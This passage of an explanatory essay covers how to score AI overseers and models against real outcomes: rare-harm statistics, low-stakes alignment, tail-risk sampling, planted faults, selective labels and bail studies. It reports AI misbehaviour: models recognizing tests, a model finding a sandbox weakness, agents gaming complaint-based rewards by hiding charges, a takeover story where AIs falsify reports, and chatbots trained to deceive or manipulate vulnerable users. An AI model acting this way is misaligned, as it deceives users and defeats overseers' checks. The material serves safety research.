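where d is her average advantage per case and s is the standard deviation of that advantage. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. With d = 0.001705 and s = 0.0330, the answer is about 2,900 cases. The original 1,000 would have revealed her skill only about 37% of the time.

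Now suppose harm occurs once in 10,000 cases, and she still catches half of it by flagging 5% of them.

| Overall rate of harm | Rate among flagged cases | Rate among the rest | Cases needed | Harms among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 1.05% | about 2,900 | about 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 19,000 | about 700,000 | about 70 |

At 400 changes a year, the shop's engineer would need about seven years to review 2,900 changes and 1,750 years to review 700,000. The number of harms needed hardly changes with the rate, because harms provide nearly all the evidence. At the 2% rate, a harm she flags improves her score relative to his by 0.32, while a harmless case she leaves unflagged improves it by only 0.0003. For very rare harms, the number of cases needed is about 70 divided by the harm rate.

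Learning which overseer to trust requires those 60 or 70 harms to happen to people. A shop can accept that many double charges, since it can refund the customers, but a hospital would shut the system down long before it had leaked patient files that many times.

Other tests need fewer harms. The logarithmic score needs about 30 in either example, and five may be enough if the shop asks only whether her flags are better than chance. Random flags on 5% of cases would catch two or more of five harms only 2.3% of the time, while hers would do so 81% of the time. But this last test doesn't check her probabilities, and it gives only a rough estimate of her skill. If she caught two of the five, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 5% to 85%.

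### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether it is acceptable to wait for even five harms depends on how much damage each one does. In his post *low stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Errors still happen in such a setting, but developers can find them afterwards and train them away. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do damage that later training will not undo.

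Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make, k the number of decisions that pass before developers can retrain the system on the results, and T the total number of decisions. His goal is for the system's total loss, compared with a system that acts as people want, to be at most a constant times

ρk√T.

Suppose a bad decision costs the shop at most $50 and retraining takes effect after 10 decisions. Ignoring the constant, the bound is $50,000 after 10,000 decisions, or $5 per decision. After a million decisions it is $500,000, or 50 cents per decision, so the average cost of learning keeps falling. If one decision could instead destroy the whole shop, worth $10 million, the bound after 10,000 decisions would be $10 billion, which is true but useless because it is 1,000 times what the shop is worth.

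The argument for the bound starts with a sequence of decisions made entirely by a well-behaved system. If the real system's choices replace these one at a time, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each replacement. Developers can reduce these losses by training on the situations that actually come up, without having to anticipate every tricky case. The guarantee covers only convex problems, in which every local minimum is also a global minimum. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, though Christiano expects a similar result for them. He also grants that nobody can calculate the true value of every decision, since some feedback takes years.

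A harm can be rare without being high-stakes. A refundable double charge that happens once in 10,000 changes is rare and low-stakes, so the shop can wait until 70 of them have happened. But if an agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, it may do so on its first day.

Low stakes are not always safe either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI could still do enormous damage there if people didn't understand the steps. Scoring each approval against its immediate result would not help much, because each step would look harmless on its own. The calculation can also go wrong when many copies of one agent are running, which makes Christiano's k very large. If 100,000 copies make the same $50 mistake in an afternoon, the shop loses $5 million before anyone can retrain them.

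A developer can sometimes lower the stakes by keeping backups, limiting how much an agent can spend or starting with a small group of users. These measures work well for failures that appear quickly. But a trial with 100,000 conversations has only a 1% chance of showing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and the developer may then release the model to everyone with more confidence than the trial justifies.

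A reader's later review of *low stakes alignment* is more optimistic. The reviewer thinks existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem, and that many of the remaining risk scenarios involve a deceptive AI acting abruptly and irreversibly. The reviewer gives no measurements to support this, but if the reviewer is right, scoring overseers against real outcomes will work best on problems developers can already handle.

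### Making failures common in a test

Developers can sometimes study a rare failure without waiting for it to happen in the real world, by making it common in a test and then correcting for the increased frequency. Williams and colleagues suggest this as an extension of deployment simulation.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing a model once per request can miss harmful answers. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

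Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so they also built an unsafe version of each model. They compared the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and added the average difference to its activity while it wrote. They then sampled from the unsafe version and reweighted the answers, a method called *importance sampling*:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] h(x).

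Here k is the number of sampled answers, p(x) is an answer's probability under the original model, q(x) is its probability under the unsafe model, and h(x) is 1 if a judge finds it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe model makes every such answer 1,000 times as likely. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe model will be harmful. Each counts as one thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

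Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for one paraphrase of the question. An overseer who tested only the original wording and judged the model safe on that topic would have been wrong.

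The correction assumes that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies under-coverage as the main danger. Suppose the original model has another kind of harmful answer, also with probability 1 in 10,000, but the unsafe version gives it only once in 10 million tries. A test with 500 samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be half the true risk. If that answer does appear once, it counts as 1,000 harms, and the estimated probability jumps to about 200%.

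In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using a second one. They periodically shift sampling effort toward unfinished answers whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming. The method depends on those signals appearing early enough.

Other researchers search for the inputs that cause failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates its tests on questions that models are likely to get wrong. It reports relative standard errors of about 1% for models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 tries. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 observed failures to reach that precision. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, which a short test would probably miss.

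Researchers can also estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find the inputs that produce the most severe tenth of a model's answers, generate similar inputs, and repeat. If three stages each keep 10% and a fifth of the last group reaches the target severity, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needs only a model's answers, so they could use it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, they tested it on wastefully long or repetitive answers, using inputs from an artificial distribution. They caution that the results are reference measures and don't estimate how often users would see the behavior.

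Methods like these could test an overseer's prediction against a measured outcome, for example a prediction that a model would fail less than once in 10,000 tries. But the judge's false alarms would still be a problem because reweighting preserves them.

The choice of score matters too. The Brier score almost ignores large relative errors about tiny probabilities. An estimate of 2% when the truth is 1% adds 0.0001 to the expected penalty. An estimate of zero when the truth is 1 in 100,000 adds a million times less. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a proper score whose penalty for a true probability q and an estimate p is

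∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

A larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates, and ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero. The score also weights each case by its rarity, so an error by a factor of ten gets about the same penalty at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion. In tests on very small models, one estimator often did better when both kinds of error had about the same penalty, but another, which tended to overestimate, could do better when underestimates had a much larger one. An organization therefore has to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm before it can say which estimator is better. The score also requires the true probability, so researchers can use it only where they have already established that probability by other means.

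Reweighting can also help with real approvals, but in a more limited way. From 10,000 changes, the shop could audit all 500 that the engineer flagged and a random 475 of the rest, and count each of those 475 as 20 changes. That saves about 9,000 audits, but it doesn't create more harms to learn from, and a single harm in the random group would add 20 to the estimated total.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

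A model can be close to failing even if every answer it gave in a test was safe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close the model is by finding the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, which the paper calls the query's *elicitation probability*. It then uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

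They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. This tenfold increase in rarity shrinks −ln p by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another quarter, so the predicted probability is about 0.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2% for the worst in 100,000, even though no query in the test had a probability that high.

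The researchers tested this method on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, or 72% across a wider set of test sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision, but a forecast with that margin is much more informative than a count of zero failures.

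Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because calculating that takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues' importance sampling could supply better elicitation probabilities for this kind of forecast. They reliably predicted the worst risks in 70% of a set of 7,725 paraphrased requests, using estimates from the other 30%.

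Both groups drew their test and "deployment" queries from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. Extrapolation also works only if the straight line continues beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked it for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and a model that serves billions of queries would require a longer extrapolation. Extrapolation and reweighting, like deployment simulation, can miss behavior that a model's new abilities make possible.

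### Counting near misses

A high elicitation probability resembles a *near miss*, which *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, defines as an unplanned event that could have caused harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than harms, so organizations can learn from them sooner. Suppose one payment change in 100 sends a repeat charge that the bank rejects, while one in 10,000 sends a repeat that gets through. If the engineer predicts both equally well, scoring her on the rejected charges could let the shop detect her skill after about 6,500 changes instead of 700,000.

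This assumes that someone who predicts near misses well also predicts harms well, which may not be true here. The bank probably rejects repeats that carry the same order number, so the charges that get through may come from a different fault. A near miss is a kind of surrogate outcome and can mislead in the same ways as other surrogates.

Safety managers sometimes use a fixed ratio to convert near misses into expected harms. Heinrich proposed 300 near misses for every 29 minor injuries and one major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, published more than 60 years later, points out that people call this ratio a law although it was only an estimate. An AI developer has even less reason to assume a constant ratio, since a new model or safeguard can change it suddenly. Near-miss counts also depend on reporting, so a team that records every blocked login will appear more dangerous than one that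 ignores them.

### Planting cases with known answers

The shop can also put faulty changes into the engineer's queue without telling her which ones they are. If she approves one, the software blocks it before it reaches customers. The shop learns immediately whether she caught the fault, and no customer pays twice. This is one of the few ways to measure an overseer of high-stakes decisions without letting a disaster happen.

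With 100 planted faults, the shop could estimate a reviewer's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. It would need roughly 90 faults per reviewer to distinguish one who catches 50% of faults from one who catches 70%. The shop also has to count how many good changes each reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every fault.

However, planting faults affects reviewers' judgments. If one change in 20 contains a planted fault but only one in 10,000 would really cause harm, reviewers who know about the test will expect more faults and may read more carefully. Their stated probabilities will also reflect the planted rate, so the shop can't use them directly as forecasts for ordinary changes. A model acting as the overseer could review thousands of planted cases without tiring, but it might recognize them as tests, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all the traditional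 tests that Williams and colleagues showed it.

The shop can plant only the kinds of fault it already knows about. These now include lost replies, so it can check whether reviewers have learned from that incident. But an agent trying to get a harmful change approved would have good reason to choose a fault that looks nothing like the known kinds.

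## Outcomes that do not show who was right

The shop's staff know whether a planted fault is harmful because they wrote it. But when the engineer blocks an ordinary change, the shop never runs it, so nobody finds out whether it would have overcharged anyone.

### One thousand requests

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 user requests to an AI system. He passes 900, of which 9 cause harm, and blocks the other 100. The share of harmful requests he missed depends on how many of the blocked ones were harmful, which later outcomes can't show because the system never carried out those requests.

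| Harmful requests among the 100 he blocked | Harmful requests in total | Share of harmful requests he missed | Harmless requests he blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59 | 15% | 50 |
| 20 | 29 | 31% | 80 |
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 99 |

All three rows have the same outcome record of 900 requests passed and 9 harms, even though half of his blocks were correct in the top row and he has no skill in the bottom row. If 10 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, someone who blocks 100 at random will on average block one of the harmful requests and pass the other nine.

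Researchers call this condition *selective labels*, because the outcomes that serve as labels exist only for the cases the overseer let through. A better scoring rule doesn't solve the problem. The Brier score needs a result for every judgment, and the 100 blocked requests have none. If the company scores only the judgments on requests the overseer let through, he can improve his score by blocking anything doubtful.

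### Confidence that grows without evidence

An overseer in this position may grow increasingly confident, since 99% of the requests he passes turn out fine. Einhorn and Hogarth's *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981) summarizes their 1978 model of how people become confident in poor judgment. Their example is a manager who hires staff and never sees how the rejected applicants would have performed. People also rarely look for evidence against their own judgment, so the manager is unlikely to try to find out.

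Suppose 80% of applicants would do the job well. A manager who hires at random will see 80% of the new staff succeed. If the company then trains them and gives them good assignments, the figure might rise to 90%, and the manager may take this as proof of skill at choosing applicants. Einhorn and Hogarth found a wide range of conditions under which people could become overconfident in this way and stay so.

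They also describe a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives those customers better service, they tip more, and he concludes that he was right. He could test his judgment by giving poor service to some of them and good service to some customers he expects to tip poorly. But if his judgment is sound, the test will cost him money, so he has a reason not to run it.

### Lenient and strict judges

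American judges face the same gap in evidence when deciding whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date, so a judge who jails too many harmless people sees no sign of it. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (working paper 2017, journal article 2018), using data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. About 74% were released before trial, and about 15% of those failed to appear in court, the only risk that New York law tells judges to consider.

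The researchers trained a model to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court, using their age, current charge and criminal record. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear. But the judges might have recognized the risk and accepted it. To find out whether they had misjudged it, the researchers compared lenient judges with strict ones. Cases are assigned mostly according to who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants.

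If strict judges rank defendants correctly, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those lenient judges release. The researchers divided the judges into five groups by leniency. The second most lenient group could have chosen all the extra people it jailed from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of them were in that range. The stricter judges' jailing rate was 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient group's, and their defendants had 18.7% fewer failures to appear. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising the jailing rate only 6.3 points, or a 32.9% reduction by raising it the full 13.0.

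This comparison starts with people whom lenient judges released, whose behavior the researchers could observe, and calculates what would have changed if judges had jailed more of them. It therefore doesn't require any guesses about jailed defendants.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls a similar method *contraction* and tests it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. An AI company could use it too. Suppose a more lenient colleague reviews another 1,000 requests, chosen at random from the same source. She passes 950, and 14 cause harm. A model then ranks those 950 by risk, and the company counts how many of the harms the model would have prevented by blocking the riskiest 50. If it would have prevented 8, the model would have passed 900 requests with 6 harms, compared with 9 for the strict overseer. The company learns this without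 releasing any blocked request. But it can't use contraction to evaluate a model that would pass more than 950, because it has no outcomes for the rest.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this limit as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. Repayment data showed whether an AI system was right to reject an application that a loan officer had approved. When the system approved an application that the officer had rejected, there was no loan, so there was no repayment data. An organization can easily check a new overseer that is stricter than the current one, but not one that is more lenient.

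To estimate what would happen if the model made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from the outcomes of similar defendants who were released. They estimated that the model could reduce failures to appear by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. These estimates are less reliable than the comparison between judges, because a judge may have jailed someone for reasons missing from the data, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

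The researchers found some evidence that such reasons did not help. They trained a second model to predict the judges' own decisions, then simulated releasing defendants in order of how likely the judges were to release them. The simulated decisions did much better than the judges' real ones, which suggests that whatever else the judges noticed was mostly misleading. The results were also similar under fairly extreme assumptions about what the data left out.

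Decisions to release or detain also depend on how a mistake would affect the judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examined bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, and the results fit the explanation that judges expect less blame for a mistake if an algorithm recommended it. A reviewer of AI requests may likewise approve more requests when a monitor has marked them as safe, without being more confident that they are safe. Her written probabilities would be better evidence of what she believes than her approvals.

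### Other explanations for a result

Even when an overseer lets a case through and everyone can see the outcome, the quality of the judgment may not explain it.

Sometimes an outcome is misleading because of luck. Suppose an agent asks to reorganize a customer database without making a backup first, and one such job in twenty destroys data. The overseer approves and nothing goes wrong. Luck averages out over many such approvals, but the other causes tend to bias results in one direction, so collecting more cases doesn't remove the bias.

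A correct warning can prevent the event that would have confirmed it. Suppose an evaluator warns that an agent has a 30% chance of leaking customer data in its first month. The company restricts the agent's access to customer records, and no leak occurs. If she gives the same warning about ten agents and is right about the risk, we would expect three of them to leak data without precautions. If precautions remove nine tenths of the risk, the expected number falls to 0.3. A grader who looks only at outcomes will conclude that her 30% should have been 3%. If the company believes the grader and stops taking precautions, about three in every ten agents will leak data.

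She could avoid this by giving two probabilities, one for launching the agent as planned and one for launching it with restricted access. The company can score only the probability for the launch it carries out, but it will no longer mistake a successful precaution for a false alarm.

Users also affect the outcome. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, and an overseer rates the reply as helpful. The man waits until morning and suffers lasting heart damage. Another user asks about a painkiller, is told a safe dose and takes twice as much. Similarly, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge may set a bail amount, but the defendant then pays it or doesn't.

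The company can't fix this by leaving out everyone who ignored the advice, because people who follow medical advice probably take better care of themselves in other ways and might do better even if the advice were useless. A fairer test would assign styles of advice at random, then compare everyone who received one style with everyone who received another. Some misuse should also count against the overseer. If many people misread the dose, the reply was unclear, and a good judge of helpfulness should have expected them to misread it.

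Other safeguards can hide an overseer's mistake. Suppose an overseer approves an agent that later tries to email a customer list to an outside address, and the company's mail filter stops it. The overseer sees a month without leaks, but only because the filter blocked the email. The attempt would appear in a log of blocked emails.

*RealHarm* (2025) tests how many documented AI incidents ten moderation systems would have prevented. Like other collections of public failures, it includes only incidents that got past whatever protections the operators already had, so it provides no evidence of how many other failures those protections stopped.

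Finally, a company may change several things around the same time. Suppose it installs a new monitor for its coding agents on Monday, and on Wednesday its engineers stop the agents from writing to the main database. Harmful deletions then fall from 40 a month to 5, but the database change may explain the whole drop. If the company had kept the old monitor for a random half of the agents, it could have compared the two halves, since the database change affected both.

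### Letting some blocked requests through

The most direct way to learn about blocked requests is to release some of them. Suppose 80 of the strict overseer's 100 blocked requests could do only minor damage that the company can undo, such as issuing a refund to the wrong customer. The other 20 could do serious damage. The company releases 20 of the 80 at random, and 2 cause harm, which suggests that about 8 of the 80 are harmful. Any number of the 20 serious requests may also be harmful. Including the 9 harmful requests he approved, the total is between 17 and 37, so he missed between 24% and 53% of harmful requests. Without the test, the share he missed could have been anywhere from 8% to 100%.

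Because a sample of twenty requests is small, the true number of harmful requests among the 80 could be anywhere from 2 to about 23, and the company would need to release more of them for a precise answer. Customers would then suffer harms that the overseer had prevented, so that the company could learn. This may be acceptable if customers consent and the company compensates them fully, but it would be unethical for dangerous requests. For example, a company can't release a random sample of blocked requests for help growing a deadly virus to find out how many came from students.

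### Running blocked actions in a sandbox

The shop could instead run a rejected payment change on a copy of its software connected to a simulated bank. No customer would pay twice, but the shop would have to build the copy and keep it up to date. As with hindsight simulation, the shop would miss any problem that the copy doesn't reproduce.

A sandbox is often the only acceptable way to see the consequences of an agent's dangerous actions. It still has to contain the agent, and one of OpenAI's models found a weakness in its sandbox in an hour. A sandbox helps little with dangerous advice, because the harm depends on what a person does with the advice.

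### Assigning overseers at random

An organization can learn a lot without releasing anything that its overseers want to block. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) proposes randomly assigning whether a person handles each case with or without AI recommendations. D'Amour explains why a comparison like this works despite the missing outcomes.

Let H be the number of harmful requests in every 1,000. If the company assigns requests at random, H is about the same for the strict and lenient overseers. He passed 9 harmful requests, so he blocked H − 9. She passed 14, so she blocked H − 14. The difference is

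(H − 9) − (H − 14) = 5,

whatever H is. He blocked 50 more requests than she did, so he stopped 5 more harmful ones at the price of 45 more harmless ones.

Her results also narrow the range for his miss rate. Between 14 and 64 requests in 1,000 are harmful, because 14 that she allowed caused harm and she blocked only 50 others. He therefore missed between 14% and 64% of harmful requests. These figures are not adjusted for chance, which could easily explain a difference between 9 and 14. Each overseer would need to review roughly 7,000 requests for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

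*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of overseer as an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects outcomes only by changing decisions. D'Amour adds that the decision on one request must not affect the outcomes of others. That condition would fail if users reworded requests that the strict overseer had blocked and sent them to the lenient one. To prevent this, the company could assign each user, rather than each request, to an overseer.

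Random assignment sends some users' requests to the worse overseer. That would be hard to defend if the extra harms were deadly, so the company should have both overseers review the most dangerous requests and block any that either rejects.

Models can judge the same case without anyone acting on their decisions. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) studies biology assistants whose answers could also help someone do harm. In the study, Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro moderated saved answers using the same prompt and thresholds. Of the 1,664 answers on which both returned a valid decision, Gemini allowed 508 that Claude had refused, redacted or attached a warning to. Gemini was far more lenient, but the comparison doesn't show which moderator was right. Testing that by giving the 508 answers to people who might misuse them would be unethical.

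### Reweighting old decisions

A company can also use its past decisions. Suppose its overseers received 40 similar requests to change a customer's address, passed 10 and blocked 30. One of the 10 caused harm. Since the overseers passed a quarter of the requests, the company counts each passed request four times and estimates that 4 of the 40 were harmful.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the assumptions needed for an exact estimate. Passed and blocked requests that look alike in the records must be equally likely to be harmful, and every kind of request must have a real chance of passing. When overseers act on information missing from the records, the data may support only a range of possible values.

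That could easily happen here, since the overseers may have blocked the 30 requests because the users sounded evasive on the phone, which no one wrote down. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations. The company can check how much it would matter. If the blocked requests were three times as likely to be harmful as the passed ones, about 9 of the 30 would be harmful, and the total would be 10 instead of 4. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) develops a more formal version of this check. In simulations based on more than 150,000 bail decisions, that method accurately recovered the effects of different policies under various conditions.

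Reweighting harms nobody, but it is impossible for the most dangerous requests. If overseers block every request for help making nerve gas, there are no passed requests to count more heavily. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the usual corrections often fail for this reason and proposes learning from experts' agreement instead. If experts consistently reject a kind of case, the method treats it as one that would have ended badly. That seems reasonable for nerve gas, but if all the overseers wrongly block harmless chemistry questions, the company will record those blocks as correct.

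### When people agree on the facts

Suppose everyone at the company accepts that the strict overseer stops 5 more harmful requests in every 1,000 than the other overseer does, and blocks 45 more harmless ones. They may still disagree about which overseer is better, because that depends on whether letting one harmful request through is worse than wrongly blocking nine harmless ones.

D'Amour points out that these losses can fall on different people. In his lending example, an unpaid loan costs the lender money, while a wrongly rejected application mostly hurts the applicant. The repayment data show the lender's losses but not the applicant's. An AI company could similarly give too much weight to harms that lead to lawsuits and too little to the users it turned away.

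Judges may care about more than missed court dates, so Kleinberg and colleagues also examined other outcomes. They found that their model could reduce every category of crime they examined, including the most serious violent crimes, and also lower the proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail. People who weigh these goals differently could therefore all prefer the model's ranking. They may still disagree about which of the two overseers is better, because one does better on harm and the other on access. Kleinberg and colleagues also warn against extending their argument to sentencing, where judges consider retribution and remorse as well as the risk of another crime.

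People can also disagree because they value different aspects of the same decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an approach that scores the harm from missed court dates, new crimes and detention, then judges decisions by the total. Another approach is to consider what would have happened to each defendant under a different decision. Someone who objects that cash bail punishes the poor is making the second kind of argument, and may not change their mind if told that total harm fell.

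Advice can produce even sharper disagreements. Suppose a chatbot helps a woman decide to leave a well-paid job to care for her father. Two years later, she and her brother agree that she earns $40,000 a year less and has spent most of her savings, but that their father was able to stay at home. She thinks the chatbot's advice was helpful, while her brother thinks it ruined her finances.

Einhorn and Hogarth argue that when goals conflict, no choice is objectively best, and people can only make the trade-off that reflects their values. Even a single goal can involve conflict over time, since the choice that leaves the woman with the most money this year may not leave her with the most in ten years. An organization could score an overseer's forecasts of the facts, such as her income and where her father would live, but whether the advice was helpful depends on whose values count. The organization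 should decide whose values to use before it sees the outcome. It would probably choose the woman's own, though her brother would have a stronger claim if he had to support her.

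## Models that can influence the outcomes they are judged by

Once an organization has decided whose values count, it could use outcomes to reward the chatbot as well as to score the people who oversee it. In *outcome-based training*, developers reward a model for results, regardless of the steps that produced them. This avoids rewarding advice that merely sounds good, but it is difficult because the model's own actions help produce the record of what happened.

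### When the score becomes the reward

Any measured outcome M combines the true outcome O with an error E in the record:

M = O + E

E is mostly a nuisance when the shop grades its engineer. But when the shop rewards its agent for M, the agent can earn that reward as well by raising E as by raising O.

In the shop's accident, 140 customers paid twice and 80 complained. Suppose the agent tries two changes. The first repairs most of the fault, leaving 20 double charges and about 11 complaints. The second leaves the fault alone but rewords the receipts so that customers overlook the second charge, and complaints fall to 5. A reward based on complaints would be higher for the second change. The agent need not intend to deceive anyone. It may produce the wording by chance, and the training algorithm, which receives only the number of complaints, then makes that wording more likely. If the agent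 could edit the complaint records, training might reinforce that too.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this incentive comes with any training that maximizes a reward, because influencing the source of the reward is one way to get more of it. Better records help; for example, the shop could count double charges in the bank's settlement file, which the agent can't edit. But people would have to keep improving their records as fast as models become able to affect them.

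### A world that always looks fine

Christiano, the alignment researcher who defined low-stakes settings, wrote a short story in 2021 about AI systems that run factories, investments and defense. Their work becomes too complicated for people to evaluate, so people judge it by its results.

The early failures are visible. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the balance looks excellent until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that reports remain favorable.

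People respond sensibly by judging over longer periods and checking more sources. They penalize an adviser if a fund later turns out to be a fraud, and they use satellites to check reports from the city. The models learn to avoid anything that people will discover next year. People then add sensors and audit the auditors, and each measure works for a while. But machines build and maintain more and more of the sensors. Eventually the whole system for detecting problems fails, and by then people are dead or powerless while the records show that everything is perfect.

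A longer horizon helps but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 kinds of fraud are possible, of which 90 are discovered within a year, another 9 within ten years, and 1 never. Judging after one year removes the incentive for 90 of them, and judging after ten years removes it for 99, but no horizon is long enough to remove it for the last one.

Christiano did not present this story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expects, society is more competent, and the ending is worse. He put the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each. The story also assumes that the models keep pursuing what looks good to people, rather than some unrelated goal, and that competition would put any one country that stopped at too great a disadvantage.

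The story depends on people no longer understanding what AI systems are doing. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* gives some reasons to expect this. The systems may have seen far more data about their field than any person has, and they may be fast and very numerous. People may also automate the work of understanding a field well enough to use AI in it.

One reader of the story asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward for exposing the plot. Christiano agreed that it would if people could understand the explanation. In the story they can't, and watchdogs trained to find alarming problems always find some, so people stop listening. Another reader suggested using AI negotiators to arrange an international halt, and Christiano thought this might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster. A third argued that the story depends on both misaligned models and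 a failure to coordinate, and would lose most of its plausibility if either were missing.

Some readers also doubted that society would be so competent. A less competent society would probably suffer damage earlier and more visibly, which would give people some outcomes to learn from. Christiano himself expects people to have more time to solve these problems than the story allows.

A story can show where a set of assumptions leads, but not how likely those assumptions are. Researchers can still test the story's early steps, in which a model learns to satisfy the people who judge it without serving their interests.

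### Learning which users to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues did this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which behaved acceptably in nearly all their scenarios, and generated about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. The researchers labeled especially good and bad conversations with a thumbs up or down, trained the chatbot on the labels, and repeated the process with the retrained chatbot.

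| Setting | Situation of the simulated user | Behavior after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Wants support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | Encourages it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claims success, or steers the user away from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leaves out the risks |
| Politics | Reveals an opinion while asking a question | Agrees strongly, however extreme the opinion |

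These behaviors appeared within a few rounds. The advice setting comes closest to outcome-based training, because the user acts on the advice and the result affects later ratings. The researchers made harmful actions feel good at first, so the chatbot got higher ratings by promoting them. They concede that this is unrealistic, but it illustrates a general limit. Rating after the event doesn't help if the harm comes after the rating. Even hindsight simulation can remove the incentive to distort only for outcomes within the simulated period.

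The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users easy to manipulate, and described those users to the chatbot as gullible or dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful desires in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when it wasn't told who was gullible but the groups differed in other ways.

An audit of average outcomes could easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of these users, even if the chatbot harms every one of them. The chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on such tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. An auditor would do better to examine outcomes separately for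 different kinds of user.

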